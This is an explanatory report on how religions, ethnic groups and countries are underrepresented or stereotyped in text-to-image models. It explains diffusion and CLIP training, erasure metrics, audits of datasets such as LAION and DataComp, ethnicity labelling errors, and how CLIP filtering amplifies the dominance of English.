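# Underrepresentation in Training Data and the Absence of Religions, Peoples and Places from AI-Generated Images

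## What does it mean for a group to be absent from generated images?

A text-to-image model produces pictures from written prompts. Its developers train it on pictures paired with text, mostly gathered from the web, and some religions, ethnic groups and countries rarely appear in this data. The same groups are often missing from the images the model produces, or appear in only one narrow form. Researchers call a group underrepresented when its share of a dataset, or of a model's outputs, is lower than its share of a stated reference distribution, such as the world population.

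The prompt "a place of worship" names no faith or country, but a picture has to show a particular building, so the model adds a spire or a minaret that the user never mentioned. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, and found that about 83 percent of its images for neutral prompts about religion, including this one, were recognisably Christian. The prompt "a house" also names no country. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) traced captions about houses in a large training dataset to the countries they mention and found that countries were very unevenly represented.

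### From captioned pictures to a new image

The text paired with a web picture in training is usually its alternative text, or alt text, which website owners write for people who cannot see the image. This text serves as the picture's caption even if it describes the picture poorly.

Stable Diffusion grew out of a design by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. One network compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers. The training software mixes random noise into that grid, a little or a lot, and a second network has to predict the noise from the noisy grid and an encoded version of the caption. Training minimises

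$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the compressed picture at noise level $t$, $y$ the caption, $\tau(y)$ its encoding and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's guess. Each error leads to a small correction of the network. Over a very large number of corrections the network picks up which shapes and textures go with which words, because knowing that makes the noise easier to predict.

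To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, and the network removes it in steps, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so one prompt can yield hundreds of images, and researchers can count how many of them show a mosque.

The details have changed since 2021. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a family of Microsoft models that learn a straight path from noise to picture, a method called rectified flow. The fastest needs only four steps. Microsoft also had another AI model write captions for the training pictures, at several levels of detail. Outsiders can study such choices only where developers publish them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists the sources of a current commercial model's training data as the public internet, third parties, and users, trainers and researchers, but doesn't break the data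 down by country or faith.

Given an open prompt, a model that had learned its training data perfectly would generate each kind of picture about as often as that kind appeared with the prompt's words in training. If churches made up eight of every ten pictures captioned "a place of worship", about eight in ten of the images it generated for that prompt would show churches. Real models can deviate from these proportions, so an audit has to examine the generated images as well as the training data.

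A second kind of model, CLIP, scores how well a picture and a text match. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two lists) of the N true pairings and lowers it for the rest of the N² possible pairings. Developers have since used the score to filter training data, guide generators and grade their output. But CLIP has its own bias. To collect its training pairs, Radford and colleagues searched for 500,000 terms, starting from the words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so a festival that English-speaking editors rarely write about was less likely to become a search term.

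### Absent by default, absent on request, flattened

A group is absent by default when the prompt allowed for it but it does not appear. Examples from the test by Porikli and Porikli are the Christian places of worship and the weddings, all of which Stable Diffusion 1.5 set in Western surroundings. The test was small, and the labellers had to rely on visible symbols, which some faiths display more than others. Still, 17 percent of places of worship for all other faiths together is far below their share of the world's believers.

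A user can get round this by naming the faith, but only if the model can depict it. If the model cannot, the group is absent even when the user asks for it. Participants in *Going PLACES* (2026), a project that had people in the Global South look for failures in text-to-image models, recorded several such cases from India. Prompts for local deities, such as Boyakonda Gangamma, produced generic pictures of unrelated people. A prompt for "Onam", the harvest festival of Kerala, produced a scene of mourning.

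Even when a prompt asks for something from a group's culture, it can be wholly or partly absent from the image, depending on the model. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) compares five models on named objects such as the mridangam, a South Indian drum, and the Kasavu saree of Kerala. The great majority of the images failed the criteria. Flux.1 dev produced no acceptable image of any object. GPT-Image-1, the newest of the five, did best. Its sarees had the right colour and material but sometimes the wrong pleats and drape.

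Flattening occurs when a group is recognisable in generated images but is shown through a few repeated features that leave out its internal variety. *GeoDiv* (2026) reports that the houses models draw for Egypt and the United Arab Emirates tend to have only flat roofs. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) reports a cross for a Christian character, a kippah for a Jewish one, and a white shirt and tie for a Mormon. These symbols make a faith easy to recognise, which is part of the problem, because an audit that only counts recognisable members of each group will score such flattened images as successes.

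Naming a group in a prompt can therefore replace its absence with a stereotype. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) reports that when the word "Indigenous" was added to prompts about people in the United States and Australia, the images showed them in traditional headgear and dress whatever they were doing, even sitting in parliament. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), a study of earlier models with South Asian participants, describes the images as showing the participants' cultures through an outsider's gaze.

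### The group that needs no name

The bare prompt favours some groups partly because people do not name all groups equally often. Linguists call a category marked when speakers signal it explicitly, and unmarked when they leave it unstated. English marks plurals with an -s, for instance, and leaves singulars unmarked. *Marked Personas* (2023) traces how scholars extended the idea to social groups, noting that American texts typically mention a person's race only when the person is not white. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) applies the idea to countries, treating the result for an English prompt that names no country as the unmarked default.

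This could reach an image model through captions. Suppose photographers label a church ceremony "wedding" and a Sikh ceremony "Sikh wedding". A model trained on thousands of such captions will tend to link "wedding" on its own to church ceremonies. The prompt "wedding" will then seldom produce a Sikh wedding, even if the training data includes them and the model can draw them well.

A version of the asymmetry can be measured in CLIP. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports how often CLIP gives photographs of white faces a higher score for "a photo of a person" than for "a photo of a white person".

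*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* covers three sets of photographs, in which CLIP matched 54, 51 and 33 percent of white faces more closely to the neutral text than to the text that names their race. For Black and Asian faces, CLIP tends to favour the text that names the race. White is therefore the default only to a degree, since in one of the three sets CLIP also favoured the racial label for two thirds of the white faces. Image generators show a similar pattern. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises 2023 work by Ghosh and Caliskan, which found that Stable Diffusion's images for "a person" most resembled its images of light-skinned Western men.

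In *Mythologies*, Roland Barthes called the social side of this exnomination, by which a dominant group passes as the unnamed norm while other groups need a name in order to appear. His example was the French bourgeoisie. Markedness describes an asymmetry in language, and exnomination adds that the unnamed group gains from it, because its members look normal while everyone else looks like a special case. Researchers who ran religious prompts through the small open model DALL-E mini in 2022 applied the term to image generators. In the opening case, exnomination would mean that a church stands for worship in general.

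### Harm without insult

Stereotyping attaches a fixed, overgeneralised belief to a group, and denigration shows a group as contemptible. Both require the group to be in the picture, so a reviewer who searches the output for offensive images can find nothing wrong with a model that never shows a Hindu temple. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) points out that researchers studying religion in language models have likewise overwhelmingly measured what is present, such as hostile associations, and neglected what is missing. Stereotyping and absence overlap in flattening, where a stereotyped image also removes the variety within a group.

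In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) borrow an example from image tagging that shows how accurate labels can do harm through what they omit. A system tags a photograph of suffragists marching with "people", "walking" and "street". None of the tags is insulting, but they leave out why the women were marching. Liu and colleagues argue that such erasure can deny a group's experiences and history, making its members seem unworthy of moral or political concern.

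A single picture of a church, generated when a user asks for a place of worship, probably does no harm, so the argument for harm rests on repetition. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, holds that people judge what is appropriate partly by what they commonly see, so a steady supply of churches could shift what counts as ordinary worship. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) warn in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* that generated content also flows back into the internet and becomes training material for later models, which would then have even less to learn from. Both arguments concern likely effects, and neither rests on measurements of people who looked at generated images.

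### Counting an absence

Schwöbel and colleagues also supplied a way to put a number on absence. They made it for country names in language models, but the arithmetic carries over to images. For a prompt $c$ and a chosen ratio $r$ greater than 1, the erasure set is

$$S_r^c = \left\{ x_k : \frac{p^{\text{true}}(x_k)}{p(x_k \mid c)} > r \right\}$$

Here $p^{\text{true}}(x_k)$ is the share of item $x_k$ in the reference distribution and $p(x_k \mid c)$ is its share of the model's output. A country with 12 percent of the reference distribution and 3 percent of the outputs has a ratio of 4, so it counts as erased at $r = 3$ but not at $r = 5$.

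Whether a group counts as erased depends heavily on $r$, and the choice of 3 has no moral significance. Schwöbel and colleagues picked it because it brought their overall measure of erasure closest to a standard statistical distance between the two distributions. They mention an alternative from American employment guidance, where a selection rate below 80 percent counts as substantially different, which corresponds to $r = 1.25$. The country with 12 percent of the reference would then count as erased if its share of the outputs fell below 9.6 percent, rather than below 4 percent as at $r = 3$.

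A ratio also doesn't reflect a country's size. A country with 0.4 percent of the reference and 0.1 percent of the outputs has a ratio of 4 too. To account for how many people an omission affects, Schwöbel and colleagues sum $p^{\text{true}} \log(p^{\text{true}}/p)$ over the erased countries. The larger of the two countries counts thirty times as much in that sum.

The study used the number of English speakers in each of 127 countries as its reference. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

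Schwöbel and colleagues could read exact probabilities from language models, but an auditor of images has to generate a batch and count. In a batch of 50, a group with a fair share of 1 percent will fail to appear about 60 percent of the time by chance alone, and its ratio will then be infinite. For a small group, a count of zero is evidence of underrepresentation only if the batch is large.

### When a gap is an erasure

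Even a reliable gap does not prove harm. Nigeria has nearly 3 percent of the world's people but would appear in almost none of the images generated for "a village in deep snow". The formula would place Nigeria in the erasure set at any $r$, although nobody would object to its absence from these images.

Liu and colleagues set out what else a claim of erasure needs. In their definition, erasure is a de-emphasis of some target in an object of analysis, compared with an alternative that does less to reproduce a set of undesirable background conditions. Both the object and the alternative have to reflect the same base knowledge, meaning whatever one may fairly expect the output to draw on. They wrote the definition for language systems, but it fits the opening case without much strain:

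| Component | Meaning | "A place of worship" |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what goes missing | Faiths other than Christianity, and their buildings |
| Object of analysis | Where one looks for the erasure | A large batch of images for this prompt |
| Background conditions | Social or historical patterns that ought not to continue | A habit of treating the church as the normal place of worship and other buildings as foreign |
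| Base knowledge | What the output should reflect | The prompt, which names no faith, and the places where people in fact worship |
| Alternative | A better output that reflects the same knowledge | A batch in which mosques, temples, synagogues and gurdwaras appear regularly beside churches |
| De-emphasis | How the output falls short of the alternative | Christian images take 83 percent and leave 17 percent for all the rest |

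The snowy village fails this test at the base knowledge, because the prompt rules out Nigeria. The place of worship passes only if one accepts the entries in the third column, several of which are open to dispute. A parish that commissions pictures for its newsletter may reasonably expect churches. The background conditions also need support from history or sociology, which counting images cannot provide.

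Liu and colleagues make the same objection to the formula. They ask why a model's probabilities should match English-speaking populations when they could equally be compared with the countries where its users live. They also find it unclear whether the measure concerns the erasure of countries or of the English speakers in them. They object that these choices are not justified. The imbalance that Schwöbel and colleagues measured is real, but it might be smaller or larger with a different reference.

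Researchers most often leave out the alternative, meaning what a better output would have been. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and frequently had to infer it. For images, an existing source can sometimes serve as a rough guide. When Porikli and Porikli used favourable descriptions of places, such as "a beautiful town", 99 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images showed Western places, against about 62 percent of the pictures from Google's image search. The search results are not a standard of fairness, but they show that a wider range was possible.

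Stating the alternative also determines how many images one has to examine. A picture of one building can usually show only one faith's place of worship, so for the prompt "a place of worship", erasure can appear only as a pattern across many pictures. For a prompt such as "leaders of the world's major religions at a meeting", one image without a Muslim could be enough to show erasure.

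## Which places, ethnic groups and religions are scarce in image datasets?

Researchers began counting where training pictures come from several years before text-to-image models came into wide use. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined ImageNet and Open Images, two photo collections used to train object-recognition software. They could use web addresses and accompanying text to assign a country to about 2 million of the 9 million Open Images photographs. Of these, 1 percent came from China and 2 percent from India, although the two countries had more than a third of the world's people. The figures for ImageNet were almost the same. According to a review of earlier work by Basu and colleagues, *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries and colleagues, 2019) also found too many pictures from North America and Europe.

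Text-to-image models train on far larger collections. LAION-5B, the best-known public one, consists of 5.86 billion links to web pictures with their alt text, and few of these pictures have a reliable record of where they were taken. In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) called for better documentation of where image-text pairs come from. Three years later, they and three colleagues tried to infer those origins from the captions.

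### From a caption to a country

The 2026 audit covers three datasets with English captions: Re-LAION2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B after a safety clean-up), DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions 12M (CC12M). Basu and colleagues chose 20 common things, including houses, kitchens, cars, roads, beaches, flags and wedding dresses. For each thing, they collected up to a million captions per dataset that contained the word for it.

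Searching captions for place names is an unreliable way to locate them, because many place names are also ordinary words or occur in several countries. "Buffalo" can be a city or an animal, and there is a Cambridge in England and another in Massachusetts. The errors are worst for the places suspected of being scarce. On test sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Tajikistan and Yemen, only 13 percent of the countries this method assigned were correct. On ordinary web captions, its assignments were usually right, but it found only 28 percent of the countries it should have found.

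Basu and colleagues therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a procedure called extract-retrieve-predict. The model first extracts the place name from the caption, if there is one. The software then retrieves the ten closest matches, with their countries, from GeoNames, a public database of places. Finally, the model predicts the country from the caption and these candidates. For "Cambridge", the candidates would include both cities, and the rest of the caption may show which one the writer meant. On the sentences about ten small economies, 95 percent of the procedure's assignments were correct, and it found 91 percent of the countries. Those sentences came from Wikipedia, and web captions are often written less carefully, so the procedure may do worse on web captions about small countries.

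A picture with the word "house" in its caption may show the people who live there and not the house. To remove such pictures, the researchers had crowd workers mark whether the thing named was visible in roughly 600 pictures for each of the 20 words, then trained a classifier on the answers.

The choice of method can change the ranking of countries. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) searched the captions of an older dataset of about 400 million image-caption pairs for country names alone. China came first with 1.78 million pictures, ahead of France, the United States and India. This search misses American captions that mention only Ohio or Brooklyn, and it may count captions about china, the porcelain, as mentions of the country. It also covered pictures of every kind, so the two audits are not directly comparable. A country can also be common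 in a dataset while its inhabitants are much less so. Under a quarter of the pictures for China showed a person, compared with 36 percent for the United States.

### Where the located pictures come from

In the audit by Basu and colleagues, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together account for 48.0 percent of the captions that point to a country. South America accounts for 1.8 percent and Africa for 3.8 percent. The researchers found 30,818 pictures of American kitchens in Re-LAION2B-en and 144 of Moroccan kitchens, a ratio of 214 to 1, though the American population is about nine times as large as the Moroccan.

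The three datasets hardly differ in this respect. In each, fifteen countries supply between 71 and 77 percent of the located captions, and 12 of the 15 are the same in all three. Combining the datasets would therefore add little balance. The audit also covers samples of LAION captions in four other languages, where the distribution differs. The table compares each continent's percentage of the located captions, averaged over the things studied, with its rounded percentage of the world's population.

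| Continent | World population | Re-LAION2B-en | DataComp1B | CC12M | Spanish | Japanese | Greek | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 8 | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 14.7 | 20.2 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 9 | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 40.9 | 10.3 | 47.4 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 59 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 70.4 | 21.6 | 92.6 |
| Africa | 19 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Oceania | 1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
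| South America | 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

Africa has about a fifth of the English captions it would have if they were distributed by population. South America and Asia each have about a third, even though Asia ranks third among the continents in number of captions.

South America's share rises to 26.4 percent in Spanish captions, which suggests that many pictures of the continent are on the web but have captions in its own languages. Developers who train only on English captions, as those of Stable Diffusion 1.3 did, leave those pictures out. Africa's share stays below 4 percent in every column, but the audit did not include Arabic, French, Swahili or Hausa captions, where African pictures may be more common.

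In the English datasets, a country's share tends to rise with the size of its economy. The correlation with total GDP is about 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. In Re-LAION2B-en, the correlation is only 0.26 with population and 0.34 with the number of internet users, so having many people online does not by itself bring a country into the data. One plausible reason is that businesses publish so many of the pictures. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 25 most common web domains supply about 36 percent of the pictures in a 1.2-billion-picture subset of LAION-5B. These domains belong mainly to online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts.

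Houses are an exception, with a GDP correlation of only 0.28. Europe supplies 61 percent of the located house captions in Re-LAION2B-en, possibly because British estate agents put so many advertisements online.

Population is a poor benchmark for things such as beaches, so for eight of the 20 things, Basu and colleagues compared the captions with other real-world figures, such as the number of households for houses and the length of coastline for beaches. They counted a country as underrepresented if its share of the captions was below two thirds of its real-world share, and as overrepresented if it was above one and a half times that share. The lower cutoff comes from the erasure ratio of Schwöbel and colleagues, with a threshold of 1.5 instead of 3. On average, 33.8 percent of countries were underrepresented in Re-LAION2B-en and 32.4 percent were overrepresented. The United States was consistently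 overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

Some of the real-world figures behind these averages are doubtful. For mountains, the researchers used average elevation, which gives tiny Bhutan a larger share than the United States. Unsurprisingly, mountains then show the highest rate of underrepresentation, at 56.2 percent of countries. For jewellery, they used exports, which a few countries dominate, so 70.8 percent of countries come out as overrepresented. The comparison is sounder for houses, where 47.5 percent of countries are underrepresented, because the number of households is close to what one would want to know.

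### More pictures, but not always more variety

A country might have few pictures that nevertheless show many sides of it, or thousands that all look alike. To measure this, Basu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains. The software uses CLIP to calculate how similar each pair of the N pictures is. The results form an N-by-N table K, and the score is

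$$\text{div}(S) = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of K/N, which show how far the variation in the set concentrates in a few directions. A hundred copies of one picture score 1, and a hundred pictures with nothing in common score 100.

Countries with more pictures in a dataset don't always have more varied ones. In Re-LAION2B-en, the rank correlation between the number of pictures a country has and their variety averaged only 0.54, ranging from 0.25 for apartments to 0.93 for valleys. Norway has 715 pictures of roads and Mexico 274, yet Norway scores 8.8 for variety and Mexico 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly show roads in mountain scenery, along with bridges. More of the Mexican pictures include people and cars, and their captions mention police and migrants, among other subjects.

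Part of Mexico's higher score therefore seems to come from events on its roads that may have made the news, and the score does not measure how fully the dataset portrays the country. The correlation also leaves out the countries with the fewest pictures, because the researchers calculated a score only where a country had more than 100 pictures of a given subject. It is unknown how varied the few pictures from those countries are.

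The number of pictures of a country also doesn't show who took them. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that web photographs of African countries often reflect a Western perspective rather than a local one. Adding more such pictures would raise a country's share without showing more of how its people see it.

### Ethnicity as others perceive it

Researchers who count ethnic groups in images need people or software to guess each pictured person's ethnicity. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) used crowd workers to label 35,347 people in Conceptual Captions, an earlier web dataset of 3.3 million image-caption pairs. Three workers judged each person from a picture cropped to keep the surroundings from influencing them. By majority vote, they labeled 62.5 percent of the people White. The labels "Indian" and "East Asian" each went to fewer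 than 3 percent, and "Southeast Asian" went to 0.6 percent.

Later audits used software to cover more people and found similar proportions. Girrbach and colleagues classified almost 200 million people in LAION-400M. About 28 percent were labelled "White", roughly four times as many as "Black", the next largest group. More than half were labelled "unclear", often because the picture gave no usable cue, so White people make up more than half of those with an ethnic label. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) reports that two face-analysis programs classified between 50 and 60 percent of 79,902 faces from LAION-5B as White.

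Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also compared the English and multilingual parts of LAION-5B and found the multilingual part only slightly more diverse. This seems inconsistent with the large shifts that Basu and colleagues found between languages. Perhaps captions in European languages outnumber the others in the multilingual part. If so, adding all of it to the training data would increase diversity less than adding, for example, only the Hindi captions.

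All these figures record how an observer or a program classifies someone's appearance. Appearance matters for image generation because models learn from it and users judge the people in generated images by it. But these labels do not establish a person's ancestry, nationality or sense of identity. Observers also often disagree. Girrbach and colleagues had two people check 648 pictures and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.65 between the two people and averaged 0.64 between them and the software. They most often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

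Such disagreement can make a group nearly disappear from the totals. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, workers chose "Middle Eastern" 5,513 times, about 5 percent of all votes. After the majority vote, only 373 of the people pictured, about 1 percent, kept the label. Those people account for at most three votes each, so about four fifths of the "Middle Eastern" votes came from a worker the other two disagreed with. The White share rose slightly, from 60 percent of the votes to 62.5 percent of the people. Majority voting is a normal way to settle disagreements, but here it reduced the share of the groups that people find hardest to recognise.

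The workers' own background could matter too, as nearly three quarters of them were American. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) tested for this in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, using skin colour labels in COCO, a smaller collection of captioned photographs. They found no systematic difference between annotators from different groups. But skin colour is simpler to judge than ethnicity, so their result may not apply here.

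Software that classifies faces also makes errors. On its own benchmark, FairFace, one of the two programs that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used, correctly classifies 93.7 percent of White faces and 75.4 percent of others. Even a low error rate can distort the count of a small group. Suppose a group makes up 1 percent of the faces, and a program correctly labels three quarters of its members but also gives that label to 2 percent of everyone else. The group's measured share will be 2.7 percent, almost three times its true share. The two programs gave different counts for the smaller groups, with FairFace counting more Middle Eastern and fewer Asian faces than the other program. The order of the groups below the White majority is therefore uncertain, though the majority itself is well established.

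The audits' categories leave out many peoples. All three audits used some version of a list that includes Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern and White but has no entry for Indigenous peoples or Pacific Islanders. Kurds and Arabs would both count as Middle Eastern, and Yoruba and Jamaicans as Black. If a dataset contained thousands of Arabs and hardly any Kurds, an audit with these categories would not show it.

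When a dataset has few pictures of a group, each kind of picture also has more influence on what a model learns about that group. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. People whom the software labelled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often in pictures with matching captions as in the dataset overall. A model therefore learns what Middle Eastern people look like from a small set of pictures, a disproportionate number of which have captions about crime.

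### Why religion is hard to count

None of these audits counts religions. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues list religious attire among the characteristics future work could study. Basu and colleagues included no place of worship among the 20 things in their audit, and they avoided broad categories such as festivals because these vary across cultures. The available evidence on religion comes from studies with other aims.

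The closest evidence on religion comes from a study by Taylor and colleagues of a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture, which developers have used to select training data. They compared the captions of about 1.2 billion pictures with those of the roughly 625,000 that the program rated highest. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more common among the top-rated pictures than expected by chance, and captions mentioning Jews or Muslims were less common. These results show how selection changes each faith's share of the pictures, but not how large that share was to begin with, so Hindus could be rarer than Muslims both before and after selection.

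When Girrbach and colleagues looked for the topics most closely associated with each ethnic label, Islam was among the leading topics for people labelled Middle Eastern and South Asian, and Buddhism was among those for Southeast Asian men. In the published summary, the topics for White people include ice hockey, pregnancy and flowers, but no religion. Christianity could still be present in the dataset, because the method picks out what distinguishes one group from the rest, and a faith that appears across several groups would not stand out. The topics also come from descriptions that an AI model wrote of each person, so they can capture only visible signs of religion, such as a headscarf.

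Web captions seldom record faith. Alt text describes what is in a picture, and a person's beliefs are not visible unless clothing or activity reveals them. A photographer captioning a famous cathedral will usually give its name and city and see no need to add that it is Christian. Where one faith is the local norm, people have even less reason to mention it.

Caption processing can remove the clues that a dataset does contain. Conceptual Captions replaced names with general terms, so that "Harrison Ford" became "actor", according to Garcia and colleagues. If a shrine's name were replaced in the same way, a reader could no longer use the caption to look up which faith the shrine belongs to.

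Searching captions for religious words would have the same problem as searching for Buffalo. "Christian" is also a first name, and "temple" can refer to a Hindu, Buddhist, Jewish or Mormon building. Denominations are even harder to identify. Captions that mention a mosque rarely include whether the congregation is Sunni or Shia, and a photograph of the outside may not show this either.

Country figures are only a rough substitute for counts by religion. Most of the world's Hindus and Sikhs live in India, so a shortage of pictures from India probably limits how often either faith appears. But a photograph of a kitchen in Delhi doesn't show the family's religion, and one of a Hindu temple may come from London or New Jersey. An accurate count would require people who know the faiths to examine the pictures, because outsiders would not recognise some of the rites and objects.

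### The unlocated half and the closed datasets

Every share in the table above covers only captions from which Basu and colleagues could infer a country. They could not infer one from 55.1 percent of the captions in Re-LAION2B-en, 57.6 percent in DataComp1B and 58.0 percent in CC12M. Captions for islands usually mention a place, while 88 percent of those for toilets in Re-LAION2B-en do not.

Nobody knows whether the unlocated pictures come from the same countries as the located ones. If Americans tend to leave out the country when they write for other Americans, the unlocated pictures could be even more American. By a rough calculation, about 30 percent of the unlocated pictures in Re-LAION2B-en would have to be African for the continent to reach its share of the world's population, eight times the rate among the located ones. That seems very unlikely, so the finding on Africa probably holds.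 Findings of smaller differences between countries are less secure.

Pictures alone are of limited help in identifying the country where they were taken. Basu and colleagues tested GeoCLIP, a program that guesses where a photograph was taken, on pictures whose countries were already known from their captions. It named the right country for 40 percent of the houses and 20 percent of the kitchens. Larger commercial models may do better, but the researchers had no verified locations for web pictures to check the models' guesses against, and running such models on whole datasets would have cost too much.

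Outsiders cannot make such a count for the leading commercial models, because the developers keep their datasets closed. Even developers who release their models have become less open about their data. As Taylor and colleagues point out, Stability AI disclosed that it had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION data, but its 2024 description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only synthetic data and filtered public data. The closed datasets may well share the imbalances of the public ones, since both draw on the same web. But companies can also license pictures, select them differently or have another model rewrite the captions, as Microsoft did for Mage-Flow. A rewritten caption may omit a town's name that was in the original alt text, leaving the model one less picture from which to learn what the town looks like.

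## How do web collection and filtering make scarce groups scarcer?

Before an image model can learn from a photograph of a village temple, someone has to take the picture, put it on a public website and attach some text. A crawler then has to find the page, and the developers' filters have to keep the picture. Pictures drop out at every step, and at several of them groups with few pictures lose a larger share than others.

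### Taking, posting and describing a picture

ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion are offline (ITU, 2026). According to ITU figures reported by Xinhua (王, 2026, *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*), 93 percent of people in high-income countries are online and more than 95 percent own a mobile phone, which for many people is also their only camera. In low-income countries, 32 percent are online and 57 percent own a mobile phone. In cities, 82 percent of people are online, compared with 63 percent in the countryside. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) puts the share of people online at 36 percent in Africa, 70 percent in the Arab States, and around 90 percent in Europe and the Americas.

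Gaps in internet access were wider when people posted the pictures now in public datasets such as DataComp, which draws on web crawls from 2014 to 2022. But access is only part of the explanation, since the number of internet users in a country is a weak predictor of how many pictures of it end up in LAION. For example, if a family shares its wedding photographs in a private chat, web crawls don't collect them.

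LAION and DataComp both start from Common Crawl, an American non-profit's archive of public web pages, and their developers collected only pictures that had alt text. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, which found that 22.1 percent of images had no alt text. Of the images that did, 10.9 percent had useless text, such as the word "blank". The survey doesn't break these figures down by country or faith, so nobody can say which groups lose most at this step. Website owners also write alt text to rank higher in search engines, which gives an online shop more reason to write it than a small congregation has.

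LAION's developers then removed very short texts and very small or large images. This left a raw dataset of about 50 billion image-text pairs for LAION-5B and 12.8 billion for DataComp.

### How CLIP filtering works

Much of the raw data is of little use for training. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists pictures that do not match their text, boilerplate alt text, spam, duplicates and unsafe content. A model trained on these pairs would learn from captions such as "IMG_2041" or "click to enlarge". Nobody can check billions of pairs by hand, so the developers of LAION and DataComp used CLIP to choose which ones to keep.

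CLIP turns the picture into a list of numbers $x$ and its alt text into a list $y$. The software then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists,

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

and keeps the pair if the result is above a threshold. The cosine can be as high as 1, but the thresholds are much lower because even good captions rarely come close to that. LAION's developers used 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp's developers kept the top 30 percent of pairs, which put the threshold at 0.243 for the larger of the two CLIP versions they tried. LAION-5B ended up with about 12 percent of its raw pairs.

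A pair can fail this test because the text does not fit the picture, or because CLIP fails to detect the match. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, give the example of the kiji, Japan's national bird, which is more likely to appear with a Japanese caption than an English one. CLIP may give the Japanese caption a low score even if it is accurate.

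OpenAI did not intend CLIP for filtering datasets. Hong and colleagues point out that its documentation put every deployed use of the model out of scope. They also suspect that the filter favours image-text pairs resembling CLIP's own training data, but they could not check this because OpenAI never released that data. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) describes how LAION's developers filtered with a CLIP model that OpenAI had trained on this data, so the English slant of OpenAI's search terms could pass into LAION as well.

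### English rises from a third to more than half

Hong and colleagues repeated DataComp's filtering on its smallest public pool, a sample of 12.8 million raw pairs. Filtering with the larger CLIP version and the 0.243 threshold left 3.84 million pairs. They then compared each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that survived. To sort the pairs into groups, they searched the captions for identity words, detected the language of 100,000 captions, and looked up the web addresses the pictures came from.

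English was the most common language, with 35.5 percent of the raw captions, and it had the highest pass rate, 0.48. If a group has a share $s$ of the raw data and a pass rate $p$, and the filter keeps a fraction $P$ of everything, the group's share after filtering is

$$s' = \frac{s\,p}{P}$$

English's share rises from 35.5 to about 57 percent (0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30). The combined share of all other languages falls from 64.5 to about 43 percent, because only about one in five of their pairs passes the filter. A language with a pass rate of 0.10 would lose two thirds of its share.

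The languages with the next highest pass rates were Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese, possibly because they resemble English. Among languages with at least 100 captions in the sample, the filter tended to remove a larger share of captions in the rarer ones. Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification.

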